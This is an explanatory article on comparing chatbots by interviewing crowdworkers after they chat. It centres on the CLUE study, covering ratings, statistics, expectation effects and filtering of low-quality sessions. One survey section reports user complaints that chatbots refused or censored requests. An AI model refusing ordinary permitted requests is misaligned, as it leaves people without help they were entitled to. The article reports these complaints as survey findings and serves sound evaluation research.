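# Comparing Language Models by Interviewing Crowdworkers After They Chat

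## Asking users which language model is better

Post-interaction interviewing is a way of comparing large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each participant chats with one model and, right after, answers an interviewer's questions about the chat in their own words. Researchers then sort the answers into categories and turn some of them into scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on six chatbots in *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* and got two results that are hard to reconcile. The users' own ratings averaged 4.58 on a scale of 1 to 5. But when a language model scored what the same users had typed about their general impression, the average was 1.97 on a scale of 1 to 3, where 2 means "mediocre".

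Perhaps people give high ratings more readily than they give praise. Or perhaps the scoring program was too harsh, in which case the users liked the chatbots about as much as their ratings suggest. The answer depends on details of the method, and it matters to anyone who picks a model by asking its users.

### Four ways to judge a model

The most common way to compare language models is to score them on benchmarks, which requires no users. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, give as examples MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and HumanEval, which runs the code a model has written to see whether it passes tests. Benchmarks cost little and anyone can repeat them, but Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, thought them a poor guide to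 everyday use. Real requests are open-ended, test questions leak into training data over time, and many tasks, such as planning a holiday, have no agreed right answer.

Their alternative, Chatbot Arena, is a public website that opened in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes by pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists as "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues asked for votes instead of scores because they saw no easy way to hold so many strangers to one grading standard, which picking the better of two answers doesn't require.

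The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the votes into a ranking by giving each competitor a single strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the chance that a voter prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). That chance is 50% when the strengths are equal and about 73% when A leads by one unit. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes and sorts the models by them. The predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding ten to every strength changes none of them. An Arena score therefore measures a model only relative to the others and doesn't show whether any of them are good.

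The format is widely used despite this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported over 3 million votes, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena had become a business with $100 million in annualized revenue and that every major AI lab used its leaderboard. Copilot Arena collects votes on code completions, and SciArena on answers to scientific questions. *DSArena* (2026) extends the format to whole data-analysis reports and also collects voters' reasons.

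The "both are bad" button is the only way for an Arena voter to judge quality rather than choose between answers. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, among returning voters as well as newcomers, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes in 2024 stayed flat. People had become pickier about the same models without changing their minds about which was better. A satisfaction score is also a judgement made without a comparison, so a 4.58 from the winter of 2024–25 and a 4.58 from late 2026 may not mean the same thing.

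Users usually judge a model with a Likert rating, a number on a short ordered scale such as 1 to 5. Each person rates one model after using it, and the model's score is the average of many people's ratings. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) recruited 75 crowdworkers, people paid by the task, through the online platform Prolific. Each did a writing task with one of three versions of a model and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Among people who used the new version, 84% gave the interaction an 8 or higher, compared with 80% and 72% for the other two. If the three groups were the same size, each had 25 people, and the difference between the top two versions was one person.

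Larger samples do not always reveal a difference between models either. Awan and colleagues surveyed users of seven chat assistants and found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction among the top three (Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek). Ratings also leave out the user's reasons, so a 4 for a slow answer looks the same as a 4 for a wrong one. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), ratings after use follow people's expectations more closely than the model's performance.

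An interview lets people explain their reasons. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They learned that teams gather evaluation data they cannot act on, because they cannot tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval step or the model. A questionnaire could have found this only if its author already suspected it. But interviews produce transcripts, and somebody has to read and sort a great many of them before they can rank the models.

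### Interviews, and why samples stayed small

Liu and colleagues based their semi-structured interviews on a handbook for user experience (UX) designers, Wilson's *Interview Techniques for UX Practitioners* (2013). A semi-structured interview has fixed topics, but the interviewer may add follow-up questions, change the order, and spend longer on some topics than on others. A probe is a follow-up question that asks for the reason or detail behind an answer. If a user says that a chatbot was fine, the interviewer might probe with "Tell me about..." or "Could you describe...?" Wilson wants probes to be neutral, unlike "So it was too slow?", which suggests an answer to the participant. In interviews about chatbots, the fixed topics are dimensions, or aspects of the experience, such as whether the model met the user's needs.

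The fixed topics let researchers compare participants, while the probes reveal problems that nobody had thought to list. But interviewers need training, and they may probe differently, which makes participants' answers harder to compare. Participants may also open up to one interviewer and not to another. The mixture of numbers and free text is slow to analyse. Wilson's sample outline runs to 90 minutes per participant, and he often prefers to have a second person in the room to take notes. At that length, the 1,206 sessions that Liu and colleagues analysed would have taken one interviewer about 1,800 hours, roughly a working year, excluding analysis. Chopra and Haaland (2023), in *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, put the typical interview study at only 20 respondents or fewer.

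Chopra and Haaland used GPT-4 to interview 395 Americans about why they did not invest in the stock market. The program followed a topic guide, and after each answer it either asked a follow-up question or moved on to the next topic. Interviews averaged 30 minutes, and Chopra and Haaland estimate that the method cut cost and time at least tenfold compared with human interviewers.

In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) asked trained sociologists to grade transcripts of AI-led interviews. The graders judged them comparable to what an average human expert could do through the same typed chat, though that expert was hypothetical, which weakens the comparison somewhat. A second group of sociologists graded AI-led interviews alongside real ones by human experts, and rated the AI almost as highly as the humans. When asked what gives life meaning, respondents wrote 142% more words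 to the AI interviewer than others wrote in open text boxes.

Sample sizes have since grown far beyond what human interviewers could manage. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, ran 1,250 interviews with professionals it found through crowdworker platforms. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 70 languages within a week. This scale is possible partly because the interviews are shorter. The 1,250 interviews took 10 to 15 minutes each, compared with Wilson's hour and a half. These projects asked about work, hopes and fears, or AI in general, whereas comparing models requires questions about a particular model that the participant has used.

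### The CLUE study, step by step

Liu and colleagues, who work at Amazon, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, named their system CLUE, for "Contextualized LLM-powered User Experience understanding". They collected their data in December 2024 and January 2025 and published the study in the 2025 *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from Meta, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Newer models have replaced all six, but the same procedure would work on their successors. The model that a participant chats with and then discusses is the target model. The steps run as follows:

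1. The researchers recruit crowdworkers on the platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and obtain their consent.
2. The software gives each participant one of the six target models at random, without revealing which.
3. The participant chats with it for 10 to 15 minutes on any subject.
4. GPT-4o, in the role of interviewer, receives the chat log and conducts a semi-structured interview, which lasts about eight minutes on average. It has six dimensions to cover: whether the model understood the request, whether it met the user's needs, whether its information was credible, the user's general impression, possible improvements, and the explicit rating, a satisfaction number from 1 to 5 that the participant states.
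5. The participant may fill in a short survey about age, education and the like.
6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filters out incomplete and low-quality sessions. Of 1,989 sessions, 1,206 remained.
7. A categoriser, meaning a language model together with its prompt, sorts each round of the interview (one question and its answer) into a dimension.
8. For the first four dimensions, the categoriser also gives each answer a text-derived score of 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) or 3 (good). The researchers average these scores for each target model.
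9. A clustering program groups similar remarks into topics, such as requests for up-to-date information.
10. Human annotators label a random sample by hand, as a check on both the interviewer and the categoriser.

The explicit ratings (step 4) and the text-derived scores (step 8) come from the same interviews, so differences in who was interviewed or how well the chats went are unlikely to explain the gap between 4.58 and 1.97. More likely explanations are how people use a rating scale, which questions prompted which answers, and how the categoriser processed the words.

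### The statistics behind the results

The mean is the average, so ratings of 5, 5, 4, 5 and 4 have a mean of 4.6. The standard error estimates how far the mean would typically move if the researchers repeated the study with new people. It equals the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are, divided by the square root of the number of ratings. The standard error is about 0.24 for those five ratings and would be about 0.05 for 100 ratings with the same spread. If two models' means are within one or two standard errors of each other, repeating the study could easily reverse their order.

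Precision and recall measure how well a categoriser matches human labels. Precision is the share of the answers it puts in a category that belong there. If it files ten answers under credibility and human readers agree about eight, precision is 0.8. Recall is the share of the answers belonging in a category that it finds. If the readers count sixteen credibility answers in total, the categoriser has found half, so recall is 0.5. A categoriser that files only the obvious cases can have high precision and still miss most of what people said on a subject.

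Spearman's rank correlation shows how closely two sets of scores agree on order. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse. Suppose explicit ratings put four models in the order A, B, C, D and text-derived scores put them in the order A, C, B, D; the correlation is 0.8. The measure suits Likert ratings because, as Awan and colleagues note, the steps on such a scale need not be equal, and moving from 4 to 5 may mean more or less than moving from 2 to 3. (Unordered categories call for other measures, such as Cohen's kappa.)

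Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If one marker gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a harsher marker gives the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, their rank correlation is a perfect 1. A categoriser could therefore agree with human readers about which answers are warmer and still score every answer too low.

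## What a satisfaction rating records and what bends it

*Disentangling individual differences in cognitive response mechanisms for rating scale items* sets out four steps in answering a rating question, which go back to the survey psychologist Roger Tourangeau. To rate their satisfaction, respondents understand the question, search memory for relevant information, combine what they find into a judgement, and pick the point on the scale that seems to fit it best.

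Suppose a woman spends twelve minutes planning a trip with a chatbot and is then asked, "How satisfied were you, from 1 to 5?" She has to decide whether "satisfied" covers the chatbot's tone as well as its answers. She remembers the good hotel tip and the slow start but forgets most of the rest. After weighing the two, she decides the chat was "pretty good," but she still has to choose between a 4 and a 5. The scale doesn't define which number means "pretty good," so someone else with the same opinion may choose differently.

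According to one theory in *Survey questions about party competence*, which deals with how voters judge political parties, people build an answer from the considerations that come to mind most easily at that moment. Those who know little about an issue tend to answer without much thought, and often change their minds after thinking for longer. What participants do just before giving a rating therefore matters. Liu and colleagues asked for the rating at the end of the interview, after questions about the chat and possible improvements, so their 4.58 was probably not a snap judgement.

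### How a 5 comes about

Some people go through the four steps superficially or skip a few, which survey researchers call satisficing. They may start doing this partway through a questionnaire because they are tired, or from the beginning because they are unmotivated or have already answered a lot of questionnaires, as many crowdworkers have. In an interview, giving a high rating can also seem like the quickest way to finish, because the interviewer is likely to ask "Why?" after a low one.

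Another shortcut is acquiescence, or agreeing with whatever the questionnaire states. It distorts results most when every item is positive, such as "I found this chatbot useful", because a person who ticks "agree" every time looks like a satisfied user. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 gives people no statement to agree with, though an agreeable person can still choose a high number.

Leniency is the habit of rating generously, and chatbot users have an unusual excuse for it because they write half of the conversation. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten people in their twenties keep a diary of their AI use for four days and then interviewed them. Three of the ten sometimes blamed their own prompts for disappointing answers. One said that complaining after a lazy prompt was like a bad driver calling a Tesla a bad car. A user who thinks this way can get a poor answer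 and still rate the model highly. The study can't show how common this attitude is, because it covered only ten people, all regular users of several models.

Leniency doesn't necessarily distort a comparison. If every user adds a point out of kindness, two models that deserve 3.0 and 3.4 will score 4.0 and 4.4, and the difference stays the same. But leniency can hide a difference near the top of a scale that stops at 5. If two models deserve 4.2 and 4.8, from users who would honestly give only 4s and 5s, the same kindness makes every rating a 5, so both models score 5.

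This bunching at the top is called the ceiling effect, and it hides differences between the things rated. Garver, a professor of marketing at Central Michigan University, describes it as an old problem in customer surveys, where satisfaction scores lean heavily positive, the top point is often the most common answer, and ratings therefore vary little. An average of 4.58 from whole-number ratings requires at least 58% of the answers to be 5s, and even a perfect model could score only 0.42 points higher.

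Users can also give a 5 after quite different experiences. Suppose Rosa and Karl both do. Rosa asked for a lentil recipe without onions, got it, and could think of nothing to improve. Karl asked how to declare the income from a rented room and got a confident answer he couldn't check. He decided he had phrased the question badly, and he wanted to finish the task and collect his pay. Their ratings are identical, but only Karl's chat gives a developer something to fix. Asking them "What made it a 5?" would probably reveal the difference, if Karl answered carefully.

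### Rating against expectations

People often judge an experience by comparing it with what they expected. Robert Morabito and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, published in July 2026. They recruited 162 experienced American crowdworkers on Prolific and assigned each to one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, or one of three Claude models of increasing strength.

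Participants saw a landing page with the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page accurately described the model they would use. For another third, it described a stronger model from the same family, and for the rest, a weaker one.

Everyone then did three tasks with the model in the same order: recreating a target picture, writing to an employer about a sales job, and inventing funny phrases from sets of initials. Before and after the session, they filled in two established questionnaires, one on usefulness and ease of use (rated 1 to 5) and one on how intelligent the model seemed (rated 1 to 7).

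| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease, before use | Perceived intelligence, before use | Ratings after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 | Fell |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 | Fell slightly |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 | Rose |

Before use, the difference between the oversold and undersold groups was statistically significant on both questionnaires. Using the model narrowed the difference, and ratings fell further the more a description had exaggerated. The oversold group still had a more favourable view afterwards, even though it had used weaker models on average. The design causes this imbalance, because nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family or undersell the weakest.

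The paper takes its title from the gap that remained after use, but it reports no significance test for that gap. It also says participants completed the first questionnaires before seeing the landing page, though the analysis only makes sense if they saw the page first. If the described order is right, the page can't have caused the differences in the table, and they would have to be chance.

Morabito and colleagues also asked what changed people's opinions between the two questionnaires. They used regression, which fits a straight line to predict one quantity from another. They predicted each person's change in rating separately from the quality of the finished work (as graded by GPT-5), the growth in the person's confidence about doing the tasks with the model, and whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded expectations. All the variables were in standard deviations, so a coefficient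 of 0.5 means that someone one standard deviation higher on the predictor had, on average, a change in rating half a standard deviation higher.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease | Change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 (p = 0.94) | 0.11 (p = 0.18) |
| Growth in confidence | 0.47 (p < 0.001) | 0.36 (p < 0.001) |
| Expectations met | 0.47 (p < 0.001) | 0.50 (p < 0.001) |

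The p-value is the chance of seeing a coefficient at least this far from zero if the two quantities were unrelated. With a single standardised predictor, the squared coefficient is the share of variation the predictor accounts for. Meeting expectations therefore accounts for 22% to 25% of the variation in how opinions changed, and the quality of the work accounts for at most about 1%.

The true difference between the expectations and quality coefficients is probably smaller. GPT-5's quality grades had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the average of three human raters, who agreed with one another no better, and noise in the grades pushes the quality coefficients towards zero. With 162 people, each of these coefficients also has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way. The expectations coefficient may be inflated, because participants answered that question themselves and a good mood could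 raise both their answer and their final rating.

Still, the grades were good enough to show that stronger models led to better work (coefficient of 0.44), while the description had no detectable effect on quality. People who did better work did not end up with a clearly better opinion of the model.

The descriptions changed how people chatted. On the initials task, users whose description oversold the model sent more but shorter messages and submitted phrases closer to the model's wording. Users whose description undersold it wrote longer messages and more often built on its suggestions. The effect was strongest on this task, possibly because it came last or because it was the most open-ended.

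The researchers advise either hiding the model's identity or measuring users' expectations and adjusting for them. Hiding it, as CLUE does, keeps a famous name from raising one model's score, provided that users don't recognise the model by its style. Users still bring their expectations of chatbots in general, but if the software assigns models at random, those should be about the same for every model, so the comparison is fair. The scores themselves are harder to interpret, because a blind rating of 4.58 could mean that the chatbots were excellent or that people had expected little.

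Expectations can also affect what people say in an interview after use. Someone who expected little may say "surprisingly good" for the same reason she gives a 5, and a categoriser would count the remark as praise. Morabito and colleagues collected ratings but no interviews, so the size of the effect on people's own words is unknown. An interviewer can at least ask what the participant had expected.

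### Chatbots that people already use

Most surveys of chatbot users are not blind, and the respondents chose the product themselves. Awan and colleagues recruited respondents in late 2025, mainly through Reddit and professional networks. They received 388 responses but compared platforms using a second wave of 237. Lewis and Sauro (2025), in *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software (2025)*, surveyed 153 members of an American panel, about 50 for each of three products, and asked them to recall their most recent use.

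Lewis and Sauro used standard measures. For the Net Promoter Score, people rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend a product, and the score is the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or lower. The System Usability Scale combines ten items into a score out of 100, which Lewis and Sauro convert to a grade. The UX-Lite has two items, one on ease of use and one on whether the features meet the user's needs. In the table, the satisfaction figures come from Awan and colleagues and the rest from Lewis and Sauro.

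| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.80 | 3.51 |
| Net Promoter Score | 39% | 43% | Between the two |
| System Usability Scale (grade) | B | B+ | A |
| UX-Lite (0–100) | 81.5 | 77.3 | 84.5 |
| Users' technical experience (0–10) | 4.7 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

Claude comes first for satisfaction and recommendation but last on the UX-Lite, so the ranking depends on the measure. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, though Gemini's lead over Claude on the UX-Lite is borderline (p = 0.05). Awan and colleagues found a significant overall difference in satisfaction across all seven platforms in their survey, mainly because Llama scored 2.95. However, no pair of platforms differed significantly after they corrected for 21 comparisons.

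Awan and colleagues warn that a five-point scale may have compressed the scores, although only 27% of ChatGPT's raters and 12.5% of Gemini's chose the top option, "extremely satisfied". Users rated Claude significantly higher than Gemini for technical and analytical tasks (4.00 versus 3.19), but there was no such difference on the general satisfaction question.

The scores also depend on who is rating. Claude's users had significantly more technical experience than ChatGPT's, and experienced users may be harder to please. In Awan and colleagues' survey, people whose first AI chatbot was ChatGPT gave it 4.16, while people who had come to it from another chatbot gave it 2.82. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the 0.85-point gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring platforms. Perhaps the second group's expectations came from using a competitor, or perhaps people who are hard to satisfy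 try more chatbots. Randomly assigning models to users, as in CLUE, prevents such systematic differences between the groups rating each model.

Both surveys included free-text questions, which supplied some of the missing reasons. Awan and colleagues asked for the most frustrating limitation and got 170 answers. Invented facts came up in 38 of them, refusals and censorship in 26, and forgotten context in 17. Complaints about censorship were mostly about ChatGPT and Claude, while ChatGPT and Gemini drew the most complaints about invented facts. The researchers sorted the answers themselves without measuring how well independent coders would agree, and they treat the counts as rough.

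Lewis and Sauro asked each participant to name one thing they disliked. ChatGPT users mentioned unreliable and generic answers, Claude users mentioned usage limits and shallow replies, and Gemini users mentioned inaccuracy and slowness. These comments are more useful to a product team than a score of 81.5. But even satisfied users will name a dislike when asked for one. The comments would score low for warmth, even though the same people were, on balance, keen to recommend the products.

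### Choosing between two models

HUMAINE, a Prolific project, also uses fixed questions, but participants compare two models on each one. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected judgements of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models side by side. After at least three turns, the participant answered five questions by choosing one of the models or a tie. The dataset has since grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026).

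When asked which model was better overall, people chose a tie only 10% of the time. They chose a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, perhaps because a chat about cooking or sport gives them little reason to think about safety.

Petrova and colleagues fitted an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. Its parameter η is model A's advantage over model B, and ν measures how readily people call a tie on that question. The chances of a win for A, a tie, and a win for B are in the proportions e^η : ν : e^(−η). When the models are equally good, η is 0 and the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). A tie rate of 10% between equal models corresponds to a ν of about 0.22, and a rate of 65% to about 3.7. The higher ν is, the more participants a study needs to detect the same advantage.

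The project also shows that grades can bunch together even when people pick a winner. Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the conversations from 1 to 5 on whether the user had achieved their goal. Although the prompt told it to be strict and use the whole scale, it gave 92.6% of the conversations a 4 or a 5. The participants picked an overall winner nine times out of ten. These grades are only loosely comparable to human ratings, because a program did the grading and the question was narrower. A preference may also be slight, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable.

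The ranking also changed with participants' age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. An average over all participants would hide these differences, whether it was based on ratings or choices.

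### The case for fixed questions

A rating takes a few seconds, while an eight-minute CLUE interview would cost £1.20 per person, before any analysis, at the £9 an hour that HUMAINE paid. That is affordable, so a stronger argument for ratings is probably that every participant answers exactly the same question, without an interviewer's varying probes. Ratings can also be averaged directly, without a language model having to decide how good "pretty decent" is. Anyone with the data can recompute the average and get the same answer.

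When ratings cluster near the top of the scale, researchers can ask people to choose between two models, as HUMAINE does. Participants then have more work to do in each session, because they have to read two sets of answers. Choices, like Arena votes, only compare models with each other, so a study that also needs to know whether the models are any good could ask for a rating as well.

Averaging the answers to several questions about the same thing also helps, because careless errors partly cancel out. If answers to similar questions correlate at r, the average of k answers has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where 1 means no random error. With r at 0.5, one answer has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of four has a reliability of 0.8. Extra questions don't remove an error that affects every answer, such as an inflated expectation.

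Adding more items to a questionnaire does not always measure more things. In a pilot for HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues had 514 Americans do six everyday tasks, each with a different model, and rate the experience on 30 measures. The researchers expected to find five distinct qualities behind the answers, but the final set had four. Participants who rated a model highly for getting the task done also rated it highly for reasoning, so consistently that the analysis could not separate the two. CLUE's interviews may have the same problem, since a participant with a single overall impression of the chatbot could repeat it in different words when the interviewer asks about understanding, needs and credibility.

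## Recruiting crowdworkers and giving each one a model

Liu and colleagues hired CLUE's participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants had to be adults in the United States with some chatbot experience, at least 1,000 completed tasks, and a 99% approval rate, meaning that employers on the site had accepted 99% of their earlier work. Pay started at $4, and the researchers raised it to $6 to attract more people. Participants spent an average of 25 minutes on the study, for a rate of about $12 an hour.

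A high approval rate was easy to get, so the requirements were less strict than they sound. If an employer didn't reject a piece of work within 30 days, the site approved it automatically, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). In *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) tested more than 1,300 American workers between May and September 2024, a few months before CLUE. The questionnaire included simple hidden checks, such as "Calculate 17 − 12" and a statement that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad.

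Workers with approval rates of 95% or more and workers recruited without any requirement both failed many of the checks. In a pilot, the full set of checks ruled out 80% to 85% of each group. Workers with Amazon's "Master" title, which the company gave to workers it judged to be high performers, almost never failed one. CLUE did not require the title, but its 99% approval threshold and 1,000-task minimum were stricter than anything Shimoni and Axelrod tried, so its workers may have been better than theirs.

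Workers could get around even the restriction to the United States. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Someone abroad with little English could presumably buy an American account along with its record of approved tasks.

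### Who took part

Of the 1,179 people in CLUE's demographic table, 58% were men, 88% were white, 72% were between 21 and 39, and 87% had at least a bachelor's degree. Only 53 were 60 or older, about nine per model. The age bands imply an average age of roughly 36, which is closer to Shimoni and Axelrod's careless groups, who averaged 33 to 34, than to their Masters, who averaged 45 to 48. However, age is only weak evidence of how carefully someone works.

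Liu and colleagues say that their results represent this population and may not hold for others. The absolute scores are probably the least likely to hold, because a retired person who has never used a chatbot could be much more impressed or confused than a 34-year-old graduate who uses one at work. The order of the models might also differ, since model rankings in the HUMAINE project varied with participants' age.

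The participants also had unusual reasons for chatting. They could pick any subject, and they chose travel, programming and many others. The researchers used a program to count topics and found that the average chat covered 6.6 in ten rounds (a round is one message and its reply). The program may have split one subject into several, but many participants were probably trying out unrelated questions rather than working through a problem. Such chats show whether a model gives good first answers, but they are a poor test of whether it can help someone finish a report. People who didn't need help when they started chatting will also struggle to say whether the chatbot was helpful.

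### One unnamed model each

Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups of users, and the standard errors account for these. If the difference between two models' average scores is large compared with its standard error, it is therefore hard to explain by differences between their users.

But no participant saw two models, which makes small differences hard to detect. For the explicit ratings, each model's average has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. A difference of less than about 0.14 could easily be chance, and 0.14 is a lot when the overall average is already 4.58.

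Suppose instead that 200 people had each chatted with both models, which would take the same number of chats as two separate groups of 200. Someone who rates one model generously is likely to rate the other generously too, and subtracting one rating from the other cancels most of that generosity. If people's two ratings correlate at r, the standard error of the difference is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r at 0.5, it falls from 0.07 to 0.05. The interviewer could also have asked each person which model was better, and why.

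Having each person chat with two models would also have made sessions longer. Participants might have tired and paid less attention to the second chat, and they would have judged the second model against the first, so the researchers would have had to vary the order. CLUE avoids these problems by giving each participant one model. This is also closer to ordinary use, since people rarely put the same question to two chatbots.

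The software also can't have been choosing among all six models for the whole study, because CLUE collected its data from December 2024 to January 2025 and DeepSeek did not release R1 until January 20, 2025. Yet R1 has the most sessions in the final data, 233 of 1,206. Either most of the data came from the last days of January, or the software gave R1 to more than a sixth of the participants who arrived after its release.

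Liu and colleagues do not break the sessions down by date. If many people in the other groups took part in December, those groups differ from R1's users in timing and perhaps in pay. If the published logs include dates, anyone could check whether this affects the results by comparing only the sessions recorded after R1 was added.

### What else differed between the groups

The table shows each model's settings, as listed by Liu and colleagues, and the length of its chats. The last column is the model's average word count per chat divided by the average number of rounds.

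| Model | Sessions kept | Longest reply (tokens) | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Rounds per chat | Model's words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 233 | 2,048 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50 | 7.4 | 390 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 184 | 2,048 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50 | 9.4 | 232 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 207 | 8,192 | 1 | 0.95 | 40 | 11.5 | 195 |
| GPT-4o | 183 | 16,384 | 1 | 1 | Not available | 11.1 | 194 |
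| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 195 | 2,048 | 1 | 1 | Off | 11.0 | 149 |
| Llama 3 70B | 204 | 2,048 | 1 | 1 | Not available | 9.8 | 243 |

A token is a word or a piece of one, and 2,048 tokens are roughly 1,500 English words. A reply that reaches the limit stops, even in the middle of a sentence. Replies were far shorter on average, so the limit probably mattered only for long requests, such as a complete computer program. GPT-4o could write eight times as much as Claude before being cut off. The limit could affect R1 the most, because a model's reasoning usually counts towards its limit and leaves less room for the answer.

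The other three settings control how the model chooses each token from candidates with different probabilities. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely candidates. Top-p then keeps the fewest top candidates whose combined probability reaches p. Top-k caps the number of candidates at k.

Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With Llama's settings, it picks them at those rates. With the DeepSeek settings, a temperature of 0.7 changes the probabilities to about 69%, 26% and 5%. The first two add up to more than 70%, so top-p discards the third, and the model picks the first word 73% of the time and the second 27%. The DeepSeek models' replies were therefore more predictable than they would have been with Llama's settings. More predictable replies may suit a factual question better than a request for a poem, and CLUE can't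 separate the effect of the settings from the quality of the models.

R1's group also had a different experience because CLUE's chat page displayed the long chain of reasoning that R1 writes before it answers. Participants completed 7.4 rounds with R1, compared with ten on average, although they chatted for slightly longer. If they disliked R1, the cause could have been its answers, the wait, or the pages of reasoning they had to scroll past. Visible reasoning was also R1's best-known feature, so some participants may have guessed which model they had and brought expectations about it. Others asked the chatbot for its name, though Liu and colleagues note that the reply was not always true.

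All six models ran on the researchers' own chat page, which resembled the popular chatbots but handled only text. It lacked the web search, image tools and other features that companies build around their models, so a participant assigned to GPT-4o was judging something less capable than ChatGPT. Many participants asked for live information or pictures, and these requests may be complaints about the page rather than the model. Leaving out these features makes the comparison of the models themselves more even, but less useful to someone choosing between subscriptions.

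### How many bad sessions got through

The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to filter the sessions, instructing it to look for signs of low quality: the participant used a chatbot to do the chat or the interview, or gave senseless replies in either one. They also dropped sessions missing the chat or the interview. In all, they removed 783 of the 1,989 sessions, leaving 1,206.

To check the filter, Liu and colleagues labelled 120 sessions by hand and found that it had a precision of 91% and a recall of 72%. They do not say whether these figures describe how well the filter finds bad sessions or good ones.

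If the figures measure how well the filter found bad sessions, 91% of the 783 sessions it removed were bad, or about 713. Those were 72% of all the bad sessions, so there were about 990 in total, and 277 of them stayed in the data. If the figures measure how well the filter found good sessions, 91% of the 1,206 sessions it kept were good and 109 were bad. The good sessions it kept would then be 72% of all the good sessions collected, so it also removed 427 good ones.

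| | Figures describe finding bad sessions | Figures describe finding good sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions collected | 990 | 465 |
| Bad sessions kept | 277 | 109 |
| Bad share of the kept data | 23% | 9% |
| Good sessions removed | 70 | 427 |

An appendix to the study says the filter was meant to catch "obvious noisy data" and was "lenient in recall". A lenient filter lets bad sessions through, so the first reading, with 23% bad sessions, is more likely.

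Both calculations assume that the 120 sessions were a random sample of all those collected and that the human labels were correct. Even then, the estimates are imprecise because the sample is small. If the filter kept the same proportion of the sample as of the whole, it kept about 73 of the 120 sessions. The 95% confidence interval is then about 15% to 34% on the first reading and 5% to 18% on the second.

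Bad sessions could have inflated the ratings behind CLUE's main result. *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?* describes Mechanical Turk workers who seemed to answer at random while favouring the right-hand end of the scale, which would raise ratings if 5 is on the right. CLUE's participants typed their ratings in a chat, so the same habit may not apply. In the worst case, where 23% of the ratings came from bad sessions and all of those were 5s, the remaining ratings would still average 4.45.

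The same calculation works for the lukewarm text-derived scores. If 23% of the answers about general impressions came from bad sessions and the categoriser gave all of them a 1, the other answers would average 2.26 instead of 1.97. That difference is meaningful on a scale from 1 to 3, but 2.26 is still much closer to "mediocre" than to "good". Bad sessions may have widened the gap between the ratings and the text-derived scores, but the gap would very probably exist without them.

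Exclusions could have a larger effect on the comparison between models. Random assignment balances the groups at the start, but the filter removes people based on what they do afterwards. If one model is so dull that some users get bored and type nonsense, the filter removes those users and keeps the patient ones, which raises the model's average.

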